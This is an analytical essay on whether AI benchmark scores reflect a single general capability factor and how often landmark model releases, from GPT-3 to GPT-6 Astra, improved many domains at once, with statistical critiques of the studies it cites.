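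If every pair of 17 benchmarks correlated at exactly 0.73, the largest component would account for (1 + 16 × 0.73) ÷ 17, or about 75% of the variance. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found 75% in a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten benchmarks, taken from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. They retained one factor, based on parallel analysis. Its loadings ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. The 75% is an average, and the share varies quite a lot between benchmarks, from 59% of the variance in Humanity's Last Exam scores to 89% in GPQA Diamond scores.

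Both of these analyses derived a structure from the data. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, instead specified several possible structures and compared how well they fit, a method called confirmatory factor analysis. Using individual answers from more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks, they preferred a structure with one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Its average error on answers not used to fit it was 0.21, compared with 0.23 for a general factor alone. Six unrelated factors predicted the answers about as well, with an error of 0.22, but reproduced the correlations between answers much less accurately.

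The benchmark-specific factors may not be distinct skills, because the more flexible structures still fitted well when Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random. But there is some evidence that training can move one of these factors by itself. Models tuned to follow instructions scored 1.8 units higher on the factor specific to an instruction-following benchmark and 0.2 units lower on the general factor. The general factor rose reliably with model size, and Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that a dominant factor like this is mostly a stand-in for size.

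### "Claudiness"

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham ran a PCA on the scores behind the ECI. The largest component explained about half the variance, and its biggest weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30. A model's score on this component is therefore close to a plain average across benchmarks.

The next component was borderline in the parallel analysis. It had positive weights on agentic benchmarks, such as 0.42 on The Agent Company, which simulates office work, and 0.35 on OSWorld, which tests computer use. It had negative weights on video and vision tests and on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Burnham's colleague recognised the pattern as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on this component were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

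The errors in the original ECI fit are consistent with this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its capability number on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's models showed roughly the opposite pattern. Although the component is borderline and could be noise, it matches what Anthropic is known to prioritise, which makes Burnham's interpretation plausible. The pattern also suggests that a jump at one developer could be broad within agentic work and absent from vision.

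Krakauer looked for specialisation by removing the largest component from 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and correlating what was left. Competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53), but seven of the ten correlations were negative. Krakauer interprets the negative correlations as trade-offs, in which improving one skill weakens another.

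That conclusion seems too strong. When a component weights all the benchmarks about equally, removing it leaves each model with scores that add up to roughly zero. A model that is above its own average on one benchmark must then be below it on others. With five benchmarks, the average correlation between these remaining scores will be about −0.25 even if no trade-off exists, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The prevalence of negative correlations is therefore not informative, although which benchmarks pair up still is.

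### Why the percentages differ

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor analysis | 66% |
| Epoch AI (Burnham) | Those with at least 8 scores | Those from 2023 on | PCA | About 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Factor analysis | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 90% |
| Krakauer, time trend removed | 19 | 5 | PCA | 77% |

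The factor's share can depend more on the choice of models than on anything else. Suppose we add one very old model to the five in the made-up table, and it scores zero on all three benchmarks. The correlations rise from 0.8, 0.5 and 0.6 to 0.94, 0.87 and 0.92, and the factor's share rises from 67% to 91%. Epoch AI warns that its correlations have this problem, because some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025 and others only those since December 2024.

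Krakauer reduced the problem by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time and analysing only the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the largest component's share from 90% to 77%. These figures are more useful for forecasting jumps, but they still come from comparing many different models rather than the best model in one year with the best in the next.

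Many entries in Hardy and colleagues' data are modified versions of a few base models, so 4,000 entries contain much less information than 4,000 independently trained models would. These near-copies also distort the estimated structure by giving the most popular families more influence.

Researchers also have to handle missing scores. Krakauer dropped every model without a full set, which reduced 39 models to 19 and favoured those that developers had tested widely. Burnham filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Those filled-in scores are estimated from the other data, so they aren't independent evidence about whether benchmarks agree. This may partly explain why Burnham found that one factor explained only about half of the variation in data from the same organisation that reported a median correlation of 0.73, but the two analyses also used different models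 and benchmarks.

Saturated benchmarks, on which most models score near 100%, no longer separate strong models. In the toy model of *A benchmark is a sensor* (2026), a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% determines it only to within about 4. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, those margins equal about three weeks and more than three months of progress. The toy model assumes that the noise is the same at every score. If the noise shrinks near the extremes, as Epoch AI assumes, the uncertainty would grow about 2.3-fold between scores of 50% and 95%, instead of fivefold.

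Burnham partly compensated for saturation with a logit transformation, which replaces a score *p* with the logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). This stretches differences near 0% and 100%. A rise from 50% to 60% becomes 0.41 units, while the smaller rise from 90% to 98% becomes 1.69. The original and transformed scores can therefore give quite different correlations. Epoch AI's rank correlations are the same for both because the transformation doesn't change the order of the models.

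The share also depends on which benchmarks are included. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture-based reasoning test adapted from human psychology, and scores on it had a correlation of only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. One factor can also explain much less of the variation across individual tasks than across whole benchmarks, because averaging many tasks removes some of the variation specific to each. *BenchScope* (2026) applied PCA within single benchmarks, and the largest component explained 50.5% of the variance in SWE-bench Verified but only 16.5% in BigCodeBench, another programming test.

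### Has the common factor weakened?

All of these percentages are calculated as if the correlations stayed constant over the period each one covers. Krakauer also analysed four periods separately, using the same four benchmarks in each: MMLU for general knowledge, GSM8K for school arithmetic, MATH for competition mathematics and HumanEval for short programs.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | Largest component |
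|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

With GPQA Diamond added, the share of variation explained by the largest component fell from 92% to 77% between the two middle periods. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers beginning to specialise after early 2024, when until then they had all relied on larger models and more data. Pooling the models from all periods hides this change. When Krakauer added models in order of release and recalculated each time, the largest component's share stayed above 90%, because the large gap between early and late models dominated the result.

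The decline is suggestive, but the samples are tiny. For a single pair of benchmarks, a correlation of 0.90 from eight models has a 95% interval of roughly 0.53 to 0.98, and a correlation of 0.73 from seven models has an interval of roughly −0.05 to 0.96. Averaging several pairs reduces the uncertainty only a little, because they all involve the same few models. Parallel analysis kept one factor in both middle periods, but the last period, with four models and four benchmarks, has too little data for the test.

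Saturation may also explain part of the fall. The average score on the five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the middle periods, which left the strongest models less room to differ. This would probably have lowered correlations even if developers hadn't specialised.

A forecast that treats the correlation as constant depends heavily on the value chosen. Suppose every pair of benchmarks has the same correlation and scores follow a normal distribution. At a correlation of 0.90, a model one standard deviation above average on the factor has about a 1 in 740 chance of scoring below average on a given benchmark. At 0.43, the chance is about one in five. Krakauer's data can't establish which correlation is closer to the truth for current models, so a forecaster should try both a low and a high one.

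## Does one factor across models mean that capabilities will jump together?

A dominant common factor is weaker evidence that capabilities will jump together than it looks. The factor describes how models differ, and one main difference is that some are newer than others. Benchmarks can rank models very similarly even if an unexpectedly high score on one doesn't predict unexpectedly high scores on the rest. The probability of a broad capability jump depends on whether these unexpectedly high scores occur together, which very few studies have measured.

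### Two benchmarks with unrelated surprises

Suppose a developer releases eight models at regular intervals and tests each one on mathematics and coding. The trend in mathematics scores rises by eight points per release, and the trend in coding scores rises by six. Each model's scores also deviate from these trends, and its deviation in mathematics is unrelated to its deviation in coding.

| Release | Mathematics score | Coding score | Mathematics residual | Coding residual |
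|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 17 | +2 | −3 |
| 2 | 14 | 27 | −4 | +1 |
| 3 | 27 | 36 | +1 | +4 |
| 4 | 37 | 38 | +3 | 0 |
| 5 | 39 | 45 | −3 | +1 |
| 6 | 50 | 44 | 0 | −6 |
| 7 | 60 | 60 | +2 | +4 |
| 8 | 65 | 61 | −1 | −1 |

The mathematics and coding scores correlate at 0.97, and the first component of a PCA would explain 98% of the variance. But the residuals from the two trends have a correlation of zero, which is evidence against treating mathematics and coding as practically the same ability. The fourth model was three points above its trend in mathematics and exactly on trend in coding, while the sixth was on trend in mathematics and six points below it in coding. The gains from each release to the next are also almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

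We can calculate how much the trend contributes. Let *R*₁² and *R*₂² be the shares of variance in two rising scores that a straight line through time explains, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their residuals. The correlation between the scores is then

*R*₁*R*₂ + √((1 − *R*₁²)(1 − *R*₂²)) × *ρ*

In the example, the line explains 98% of the variance in mathematics and 95% in coding, so the first term alone is 0.97. These shares are lower for real benchmarks. Krakauer found that release date explained 47% of the variance in scores on GSM8K, the school arithmetic test, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test. The two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.58 even if their residuals were uncorrelated.

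Statisticians have known for a century that unrelated series can correlate strongly when both trend over time. Udny Yule (1926), in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, found a correlation of 0.95 between the death rate in England and Wales and the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both had fallen between 1866 and 1911. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, showed that this can happen without a steady trend. They simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step, and a standard test found a significant relationship about three times in four. Subtracting a straight line doesn't fix this for random walks, so it is safer to correlate the changes from one value to the next.

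Epoch AI thinks some of the high correlations among its own benchmarks, such as those involving METR's time horizon and FrontierMath, are partly explained by the long period over which the covered models were released. Current models differ on both of these benchmarks.

### Correlating the surprises

The most direct remedy is to correlate residuals. Krakauer's correlations with the time trend removed, which average 0.71, are probably the closest published estimate. The correlations stayed positive for all ten pairs of benchmarks, ranging from 0.47 between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond to 0.90 between GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval.

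Removing the trend lowered the average correlation more than Krakauer's comparison suggests. The average of 0.82 for the original scores comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. On the five that Krakauer detrended, the first component explained 90% of the variance before detrending, which implies an average correlation of roughly 0.88. On the same five benchmarks, then, the average fell from about 0.88 to 0.71.

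Multiplying separate odds would be badly wrong if surprises at the frontier correlated at 0.71, but many of these residuals come from models behind the frontier. Meta released Llama 2 70B Chat four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and it scored lowest of all 19 models on the common factor. On a scale from 0 for that model to 100 for the best one, GPT-4 scored 58. Cheap or small models usually fall below the trend on every benchmark, and expensive ones are usually above it. Residuals from a mixed set of models therefore correlate even if the best score in each subject jumps at a different time.

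Kearns dealt with part of this problem by removing the effect of model size. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve of score against size, then correlated the remaining differences between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks but not all of it.

If progress on every benchmark speeds up in the same year, a straight line fitted to the whole period will be too low at both ends and too high in the middle. The residuals will then correlate across benchmarks for years on either side of the speedup, even though it was a single event. An analyst who counted each of those years as a separate shared event would overestimate how often capabilities jump together.

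Comparing models released within a few months of each other avoids the need to fit a trend, although cheap and expensive models still differ. Krakauer did roughly this by analyzing separate periods, and the results suggest that the correlations between particular benchmarks are unstable. After Krakauer removed the general component, scores in competition mathematics and graduate science had a correlation of 0.92 among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 0.13 among models from the following six months. Each correlation comes from seven models, so the true change could be much smaller.

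The best data for forecasting would be the changes in benchmark scores between one developer's successive flagship models, because the developer's wealth and the type of model stay roughly constant. No published study appears to have correlated these changes across a broad set of benchmarks.

The correlation between gains on two benchmarks is hard to estimate from one developer's releases, partly because there are few of them. Ten comparable models provide nine changes, and with nine changes even an observed correlation of zero has a 95% interval from about −0.66 to 0.66. Measurement error also weakens the observed correlation, because each change includes the errors in two scores. Suppose true gains have a standard deviation of four points and the random error in each score has a standard deviation of two. A true correlation of 0.6 would then appear as 0.4.

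Missing scores are another problem. Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.88 between capability and release date across 757 models, which is ample evidence of the shared trend. But different benchmarks covered different models, so the table of residual correlations had too many gaps for a factor analysis.

### One ability or many separate projects

Even if the residuals reliably correlate, a forecaster would still need to know why, because the reason affects what to expect from a new training method. Burnham, who found the "Claudiness" pattern in Epoch AI's data, describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and all a developer can do is raise that ability. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to do completely different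 work to improve each one. They do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

AI has resembled each world at different times. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of fairly unselected web text, but they beat specialised systems on many language tasks.

In the deep world, a jump in one domain would be strong evidence of jumps in the others, as long as the benchmarks could register them. The gains could still look very uneven. Suppose a new method raises a model's ECI from 145 to 159, about a year of progress at the recent rate. On Epoch AI's fitted curves, the model's expected score would rise from 49% to 75% on WeirdML but from 48% to 95% on ARC-AGI. Its score would hardly change on a benchmark where it already scored 98%. Unequal gains in percentage points are therefore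 poor evidence against a single ability.

In the contingent world, a better way to train models to code produces a jump in coding, while other domains stay on trend until the developer does similar work for them. A broad jump could come from several discoveries in the same year, but a more likely cause is a sudden increase in budgets, or a training method that works in many domains once someone has built suitable practice tasks. A developer with a fixed amount of compute may also improve one skill by spending less on another, which makes a broad jump less likely. Burnham expects fairly general progress even in the contingent world, but only while growth and investment keep funding it.

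Benchmark correlations can't easily distinguish the two worlds, since a well-funded developer's models will be good at most things in either one. Burnham regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Burnham is more persuaded by the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, but acknowledges that this training might also improve other skills. Even in a mostly deep world, developers could have good reason to buy the data if it gave them a small lead in a market they cared about.

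Burnham suggests testing models on something unusual that was absent from their training data and checking whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the training data contained, and benchmarks on which the best models do badly tend to get more attention. The picture-based reasoning test that Haznitrama and colleagues used is close to what Burnham suggests. Its correlation of 0.09 with standard benchmarks favours the contingent world, but with only ten models the 95% interval runs from about −0.57 to 0.68.

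An experiment would be more informative. A developer could train copies of one model on different skills and measure how much each kind of training improved the skills it didn't target. The instruction-tuned models in Hardy and colleagues' data are a rough natural experiment of this kind. They were much better at following instructions but slightly worse in general, which also fits the contingent world better.

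### When two tests disagree

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu tested whether a single number is enough to describe current models. Zhu used a snapshot of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026. Each row was one model at one reasoning effort setting, and 96 rows had scores on all twelve benchmarks.

Zhu was particularly interested in four "economic" benchmarks. On GDPval, judges compare models' answers on paid professional tasks. Terminal-Bench v2.1 tests models on command-line tasks, and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking test whether a model can use tools correctly while dealing with a simulated customer. Zhu wrote down four hypotheses, one of them in two parts, about an hour before capturing the data.

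| Hypothesis | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One factor dominates | Over 50% of shared variance | 74.5% (met) |
| The factor follows release date | Date explains at least 30% of it | 50.5% (met) |
| Removing the date trend weakens the factor | Share falls at least 15 points | 14.9 points (just missed) |
| Economic benchmarks have their own factor | Parallel analysis keeps a factor on which all four load at least 0.40 | No separate factor (not met) |
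| Several factors predict economic scores better than one average | A gain whose interval excludes zero, on most of the four | Met with linear methods |

The 74.5% is the first factor's share of the variance that three factors explain together, so it isn't comparable with percentages of total variance such as Krakauer's 77%. Removing the date trend reduced this share to 59.6%. That 14.9-point fall missed the threshold by a tenth of a point, which means very little because the 95% interval runs from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. When Zhu kept only one row per model, the fall was 24.1 points. In both analyses, the first factor still accounted for most of the variance that the three factors explained.

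In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. Parallel analysis kept only one factor, both before and after Zhu removed the date trend. In the original scores, the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the 1.57 that random data of the same size could produce. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded on the same one, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench. AA-Omniscience, a test of general knowledge, also loaded on it at 0.69, so that factor seems broader than economic work. It correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two factors.

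For the predictive test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven, fitting the method on four fifths of the rows and testing it on the rest. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77.1% of the variation in the economic scores. Three factors explained 80.8%, which removed about a sixth of the remaining error. The 95% interval for the gain excluded zero overall and for three of the four economic benchmarks.

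These results are compatible because parallel analysis detects only patterns large enough to stand out from chance in 96 rows, and a much smaller pattern can still improve predictions slightly. The extra factors also helped on the other eight benchmarks, where the average gain was slightly larger than on the economic ones. But with random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the single average predicted all four economic benchmarks better. The linear result is more credible because both of these methods were less accurate overall than the linear ones. Still, the gain is small and depends on the method, so I wouldn't call it firm.

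Neither test shows what happens when a capability jumps. Both compare different models, and Zhu's procedure doesn't ensure that the test models are newer than those used for training. Zhu also kept the other three economic benchmarks among the predictors, so a sudden gain in agentic work could have raised both the prediction and the hidden score. But the prediction errors do show that sizeable departures on single benchmarks are fairly common, even when one factor dominates. With the plain average, the typical error was 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about one model in seven will beat its predicted score on a given economic benchmark by at least half a standard deviation.

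### Predicting tasks that models have not been tested on

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had already used principal components of benchmark scores to predict models' performance on other tasks. A scaling law relates a model's performance to its size, data or training compute, and developers normally find one by training many models of different sizes. Ruan and colleagues instead used about 100 existing public models. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, they reduced the models' scores to a few components, which rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute within certain model families.

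Ruan and colleagues' method worked well on models left out of the fit. They could predict GPT-4's performance on agentic tasks from its scores on simpler, non-agentic benchmarks. This is evidence that abilities were closely linked at the time. However, most of the progress in their data came from larger training runs, which tend to improve everything. The study came out before reasoning models, so it can't show whether reinforcement learning on selected tasks has equally broad effects.

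Kearns argues that dominant factors mostly reflect model size, and this objection also applies to the main component in this method. Kearns instead proposes the structured capabilities model, in which size helps determine several capabilities and those capabilities determine the scores, allowing for measurement error. On results from an open-model leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor and predicted scores on benchmarks not used to fit it more accurately than observational scaling laws did.

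If benchmark scores are correlated mainly because of model size, the expected breadth of a jump should depend on its cause. An unusually large training run would probably raise most scores at once, but a new way to train one skill might raise only a few. In that case, a correlation estimated from models of many sizes would overstate the chance of a broad jump. Kearns's predictions are also comparisons between models, so they support this only indirectly.

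### Tasks without quick feedback

Most of the benchmarks in these studies have answers that a computer can check, so one improvement in reinforcement learning could raise many scores while leaving other abilities almost unchanged. The acceleration that Epoch AI found in programming and mathematics may therefore not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

METR has started to test some of those tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates public models on capabilities that could speed up AI research. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two tasks that depended on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored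 philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Meanwhile, some capabilities that METR measures kept improving exponentially.

If five of the six domains on a forecaster's list have checkable answers, one advance in reinforcement learning could produce a broad capability jump without making models better at choosing a research direction or deciding which evaluations to build.

The results don't prove that judgement is a separate ability, because the tasks may simply be harder. In the ECI's formula, a model 40 points below a benchmark's difficulty, with a slope of 0.1, should succeed about 2% of the time. A 14-point jump would raise that to about 7%. The expected number of successes in 20 attempts would rise from 0.4 to 1.4, and a small test could easily miss the difference. METR's finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful is therefore possible in both the deep world and the contingent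 one.

METR's results also measure performance at only one time, but forecasting a joint jump requires data on how performance changes. Evaluators could collect this data by giving the same judgement tasks to several successive models and grading the answers on a finer scale than useful or not useful. Without that data, a forecast of a broad jump is easier to defend if "broad jump" is defined to cover only skills with checkable answers.

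## How many benchmarks jumped at landmark releases?

Developers publish dozens of scores when they release a major model, so releases are a natural place to look for a broad jump. The seven releases examined here, from GPT-3 in 2020 to Claude Fable 5.2 in 2026, all raised scores in several domains. Only OpenAI's o1 jumped in more than half of the domains tested, and its count was close enough to half that a different list of domains could change this result.

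### A yardstick for breadth

Three numbers describe how broad a release was: the share of tests on which the model beat the earlier trend, how many months ahead of that trend it was, and how many domains this happened in. Launch announcements rarely give enough data to calculate them, because they usually list the new model's scores next to its predecessor's and leave out the trend. Most of this section therefore compares scores before and after a release and uses the ECI for the trend.

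In the ECI's formula, each point of capability raises a model's log-odds on a benchmark (its score after the logit transformation) by the benchmark's slope. We can take 0.145, midway between the slopes of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, as a typical slope. At the recent rate of 14 ECI points a year, log-odds rise by about two units a year, so a rise of one unit, such as from 50% to 73%, takes about six months. Epoch AI puts the rate for the best non-reasoning models at only 6 points a year, so for the earlier releases one unit equals about 14 months of progress.

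Here, a test counts as jumping if the gain represents at least six months more progress than the time between the two models would predict. A domain counts as jumping if more than half of its tests do. The estimates in months are rough because actual rates of improvement vary and two benchmarks are too few for a reliable average.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020, 15 months after GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the model. The scores below are for both models with no worked examples in the prompt.

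| Test | GPT-2 | GPT-3 | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 63% | 76% | 9 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Winograd) | 71% | 88% | 16 |
| Questions about a text (CoQA) | 55% | 82% | 18 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 4% | 15% | 19 |

None of these is a jump, since the largest gain exceeds the elapsed time by only four months. But the conversion uses a rate from 2023 and 2024, which may not apply to 2020.

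Arithmetic is a better candidate for a jump. Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3 and tested them after giving them a few worked examples. The largest model answered every two-digit addition problem and 94% of three-digit subtraction problems correctly. The second largest got only about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems right, and less than 10% of every other type. This is a jump relative to the trend across model sizes, which isn't the same as a jump over time.

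GPT-3 made no progress on some language tasks. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It scored 40% on the hardest round of a test of logical relations between sentences, compared with 33% for guessing. When given examples, it beat the previous record on LAMBADA by 18 points, but on many other tests it was far behind systems trained specifically for them.

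GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares it with GPT-3.5.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 57% | 92% | 30 |
| School science (AI2's ARC) | 85% | 96% | 21 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 86% | 95% | 17 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70% | 86% | 14 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP) | 64% | 81% | 12 |
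| Short programs (HumanEval) | 48% | 67% | 11 |
| Ambiguous pronouns (WinoGrande) | 82% | 88% | 6 |

The number of tests that jumped depends on which release date is used for GPT-3.5. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, three and a half months before GPT-4, and six of the seven tests jumped if the gap is measured from that launch. If it is measured from the first GPT-3.5 models, which were about a year older than GPT-4, only school arithmetic (GSM8K) and school science jumped, and OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's practice questions in GPT-4's training data.

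The exam results were also uneven. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in roughly the bottom tenth of candidates and GPT-4 in roughly the top tenth. But the two models got the same grade on six of the 15 Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. Three of those grades were the maximum of 5, while both models got only a 2 in English language and English literature. Both also scored 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the graduate admissions test, and GPT-4 did slightly worse on one mathematics competition, scoring 30 out of 150 to GPT-3.5's 36.

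GPT-4 is the first point on Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models, so the ECI has no earlier trend to compare it with. But it was probably well ahead of other models at the time. The first model to beat its score of 126.2 was Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later, and only by 0.3 points.

### o1 and o3

OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1, the company's first full reasoning model, with GPT-4o, which was four months old. A gain counts as a jump here only if it equals at least ten months of progress.

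| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 9% | 74% | 46 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 60% | 95% | 34 |
| Graduate physics (GPQA Diamond) | 60% | 93% | 30 |
| Graduate chemistry (GPQA Diamond) | 40% | 65% | 14 |
| College questions with images (MMMU) | 69% | 78% | 6 |
| Graduate biology (GPQA Diamond) | 62% | 69% | 5 |

In competitive programming, o1 reached the 89th percentile of human contestants, up from the 11th. On MMLU, it scored only three or four points above GPT-4o's 88%. Although the three science subjects come from the same benchmark, the gain in physics was six times the gain in biology, likely because physics questions more often need a chain of calculations, while biology questions depend more on knowing facts.

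OpenAI also asked people to compare answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1. They clearly preferred o1-preview for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but rated the two about the same for personal writing. The large gains from reasoning were on problems with a right answer.

o1 was a clear jump on the ECI. It scored 142.7 in December 2024, 8.4 points above the trend for non-reasoning models, or about 16 months of progress at their rate. A forecaster who saw only that score could easily have assumed that writing and biology had also jumped.

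OpenAI released o3 four months after the full version of o1. o3's pretraining loss was similar to GPT-4o's. *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (2025) reports these scores.

| Test | o1 | o3 | Months at 6 ECI points a year | Months at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 74% | 92% | 18 | 8 |
| Scientific charts (CharXiv) | 55% | 79% | 15 | 7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% | 20% | 15 | 6 |
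| Mathematics with images (MathVista) | 72% | 87% | 13 | 6 |
| Software repairs (SWE-bench Verified) | 49% | 69% | 12 | 5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 78% | 83% | 5 | 2 |
| College questions with images (MMMU) | 78% | 83% | 5 | 2 |
| Airline customer service (τ-bench) | 50% | 52% | 1 | under 1 |

Five of the eight tests jumped when measured against the older rate of progress, but none did when measured against the faster rate that reasoning models have followed since o1. On the ECI, o3 was only about a month ahead of that faster trend.

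One result got worse from o1 to o3. In OpenAI's tests of factual questions about people, the rate of false claims rose from 16% to 33%. But o3 also gave more correct answers, so part of the increase came from it attempting more questions.

### Mythos and the choice of baseline

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. For a gap of this length, an improvement counts as a jump if it equals at least eight months of progress. The scores are from Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview.

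| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad mathematics (USAMO) | 42% | 98% | 24 |
| Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro) | 53% | 78% | 7 |
| Reproducing security flaws (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% | 5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 40% | 57% | 4 |
| Graduate science (GPQA Diamond) | 91% | 95% | 3 |
| Computer use (OSWorld-Verified) | 73% | 80% | 2 |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 84% | 87% | 2 |

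Only mathematics jumped. Software and cybersecurity were three to five months ahead of trend, while computer use and web research were about on trend.

Todd found that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's internal index, but was close to trend on Epoch AI's index, the ECI. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, with one converted to the ECI scale. The results are compatible because Anthropic had been behind. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the ECI, about two points below the trend for the best models. The converted estimate for Mythos was about 161, which Todd had heard was slightly too high. Anthropic had therefore gained up to six points in two months, but the best available model was at most about a month ahead of trend. A forecast of a broad jump needs to specify whether it covers one developer or the whole frontier.

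The choice of baseline matters just as much for single benchmarks. In June, Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model for general use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as the best model on nearly all the benchmarks tested. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that it scored 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous public model, and 58.6% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 therefore leads GPT-5.5 by about 22 points and Opus 4.8 by about 11, but Mythos Preview by less than three.

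The increase in mathematics looks even larger over a longer period. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier, where Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% in early 2026. GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so most of that rise came before Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5 set a record on its knowledge test by answering more questions correctly rather than by hallucinating less.

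### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has the most detailed table of any of these releases. The table compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol, released about two months earlier, on 31 capability tests, not counting composite indexes and safety tests.

| Domain | Tests | Jumps | A large gain | A small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 1 | FrontierMath Tier 4, 83.0% to 97.6% | |
| Long documents | 2 | 2 | Finding details in very long texts, 73.8% to 96.3% | |
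| Cybersecurity | 5 | 3 | SRE-Bench, 55.9% to 88.0% | SEC-Bench Pro, 79.1% to 85.4% |
| Abstract puzzles | 3 | 1 | ARC-AGI-3, 7.8% to 99.9% | ARC-AGI-1, 97.5% to 98.5% |
| Computer and office work | 9 | 3 | Transcribing sheet music, 0.19 to 0.84 | BrowseComp, 90.4% to 91.5% |
| Science and health | 6 | 1 | Terminal-Bench Science, 22.4% to 64.6% | LifeSciBench, 59.9% to 60.3% |
| Software | 5 | 0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 37.3% to 57.9% | DeepSWE, 72.7% to 74.1% |

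Astra gained more than two months of progress on 19 of the 31 tests, and 11 of those gains were jumps. Six of the seven domains had a jump on at least one test, but only three had jumps on more than half of their tests. The release therefore looks much broader when we count domains with any jump than when we count domains where most tests jumped.

The count of 11 jumps also depends on the assumed slope. It would fall to 7 if every benchmark were as steep as ARC-AGI and rise to 14, still less than half of the tests, if every benchmark were as shallow as WeirdML.

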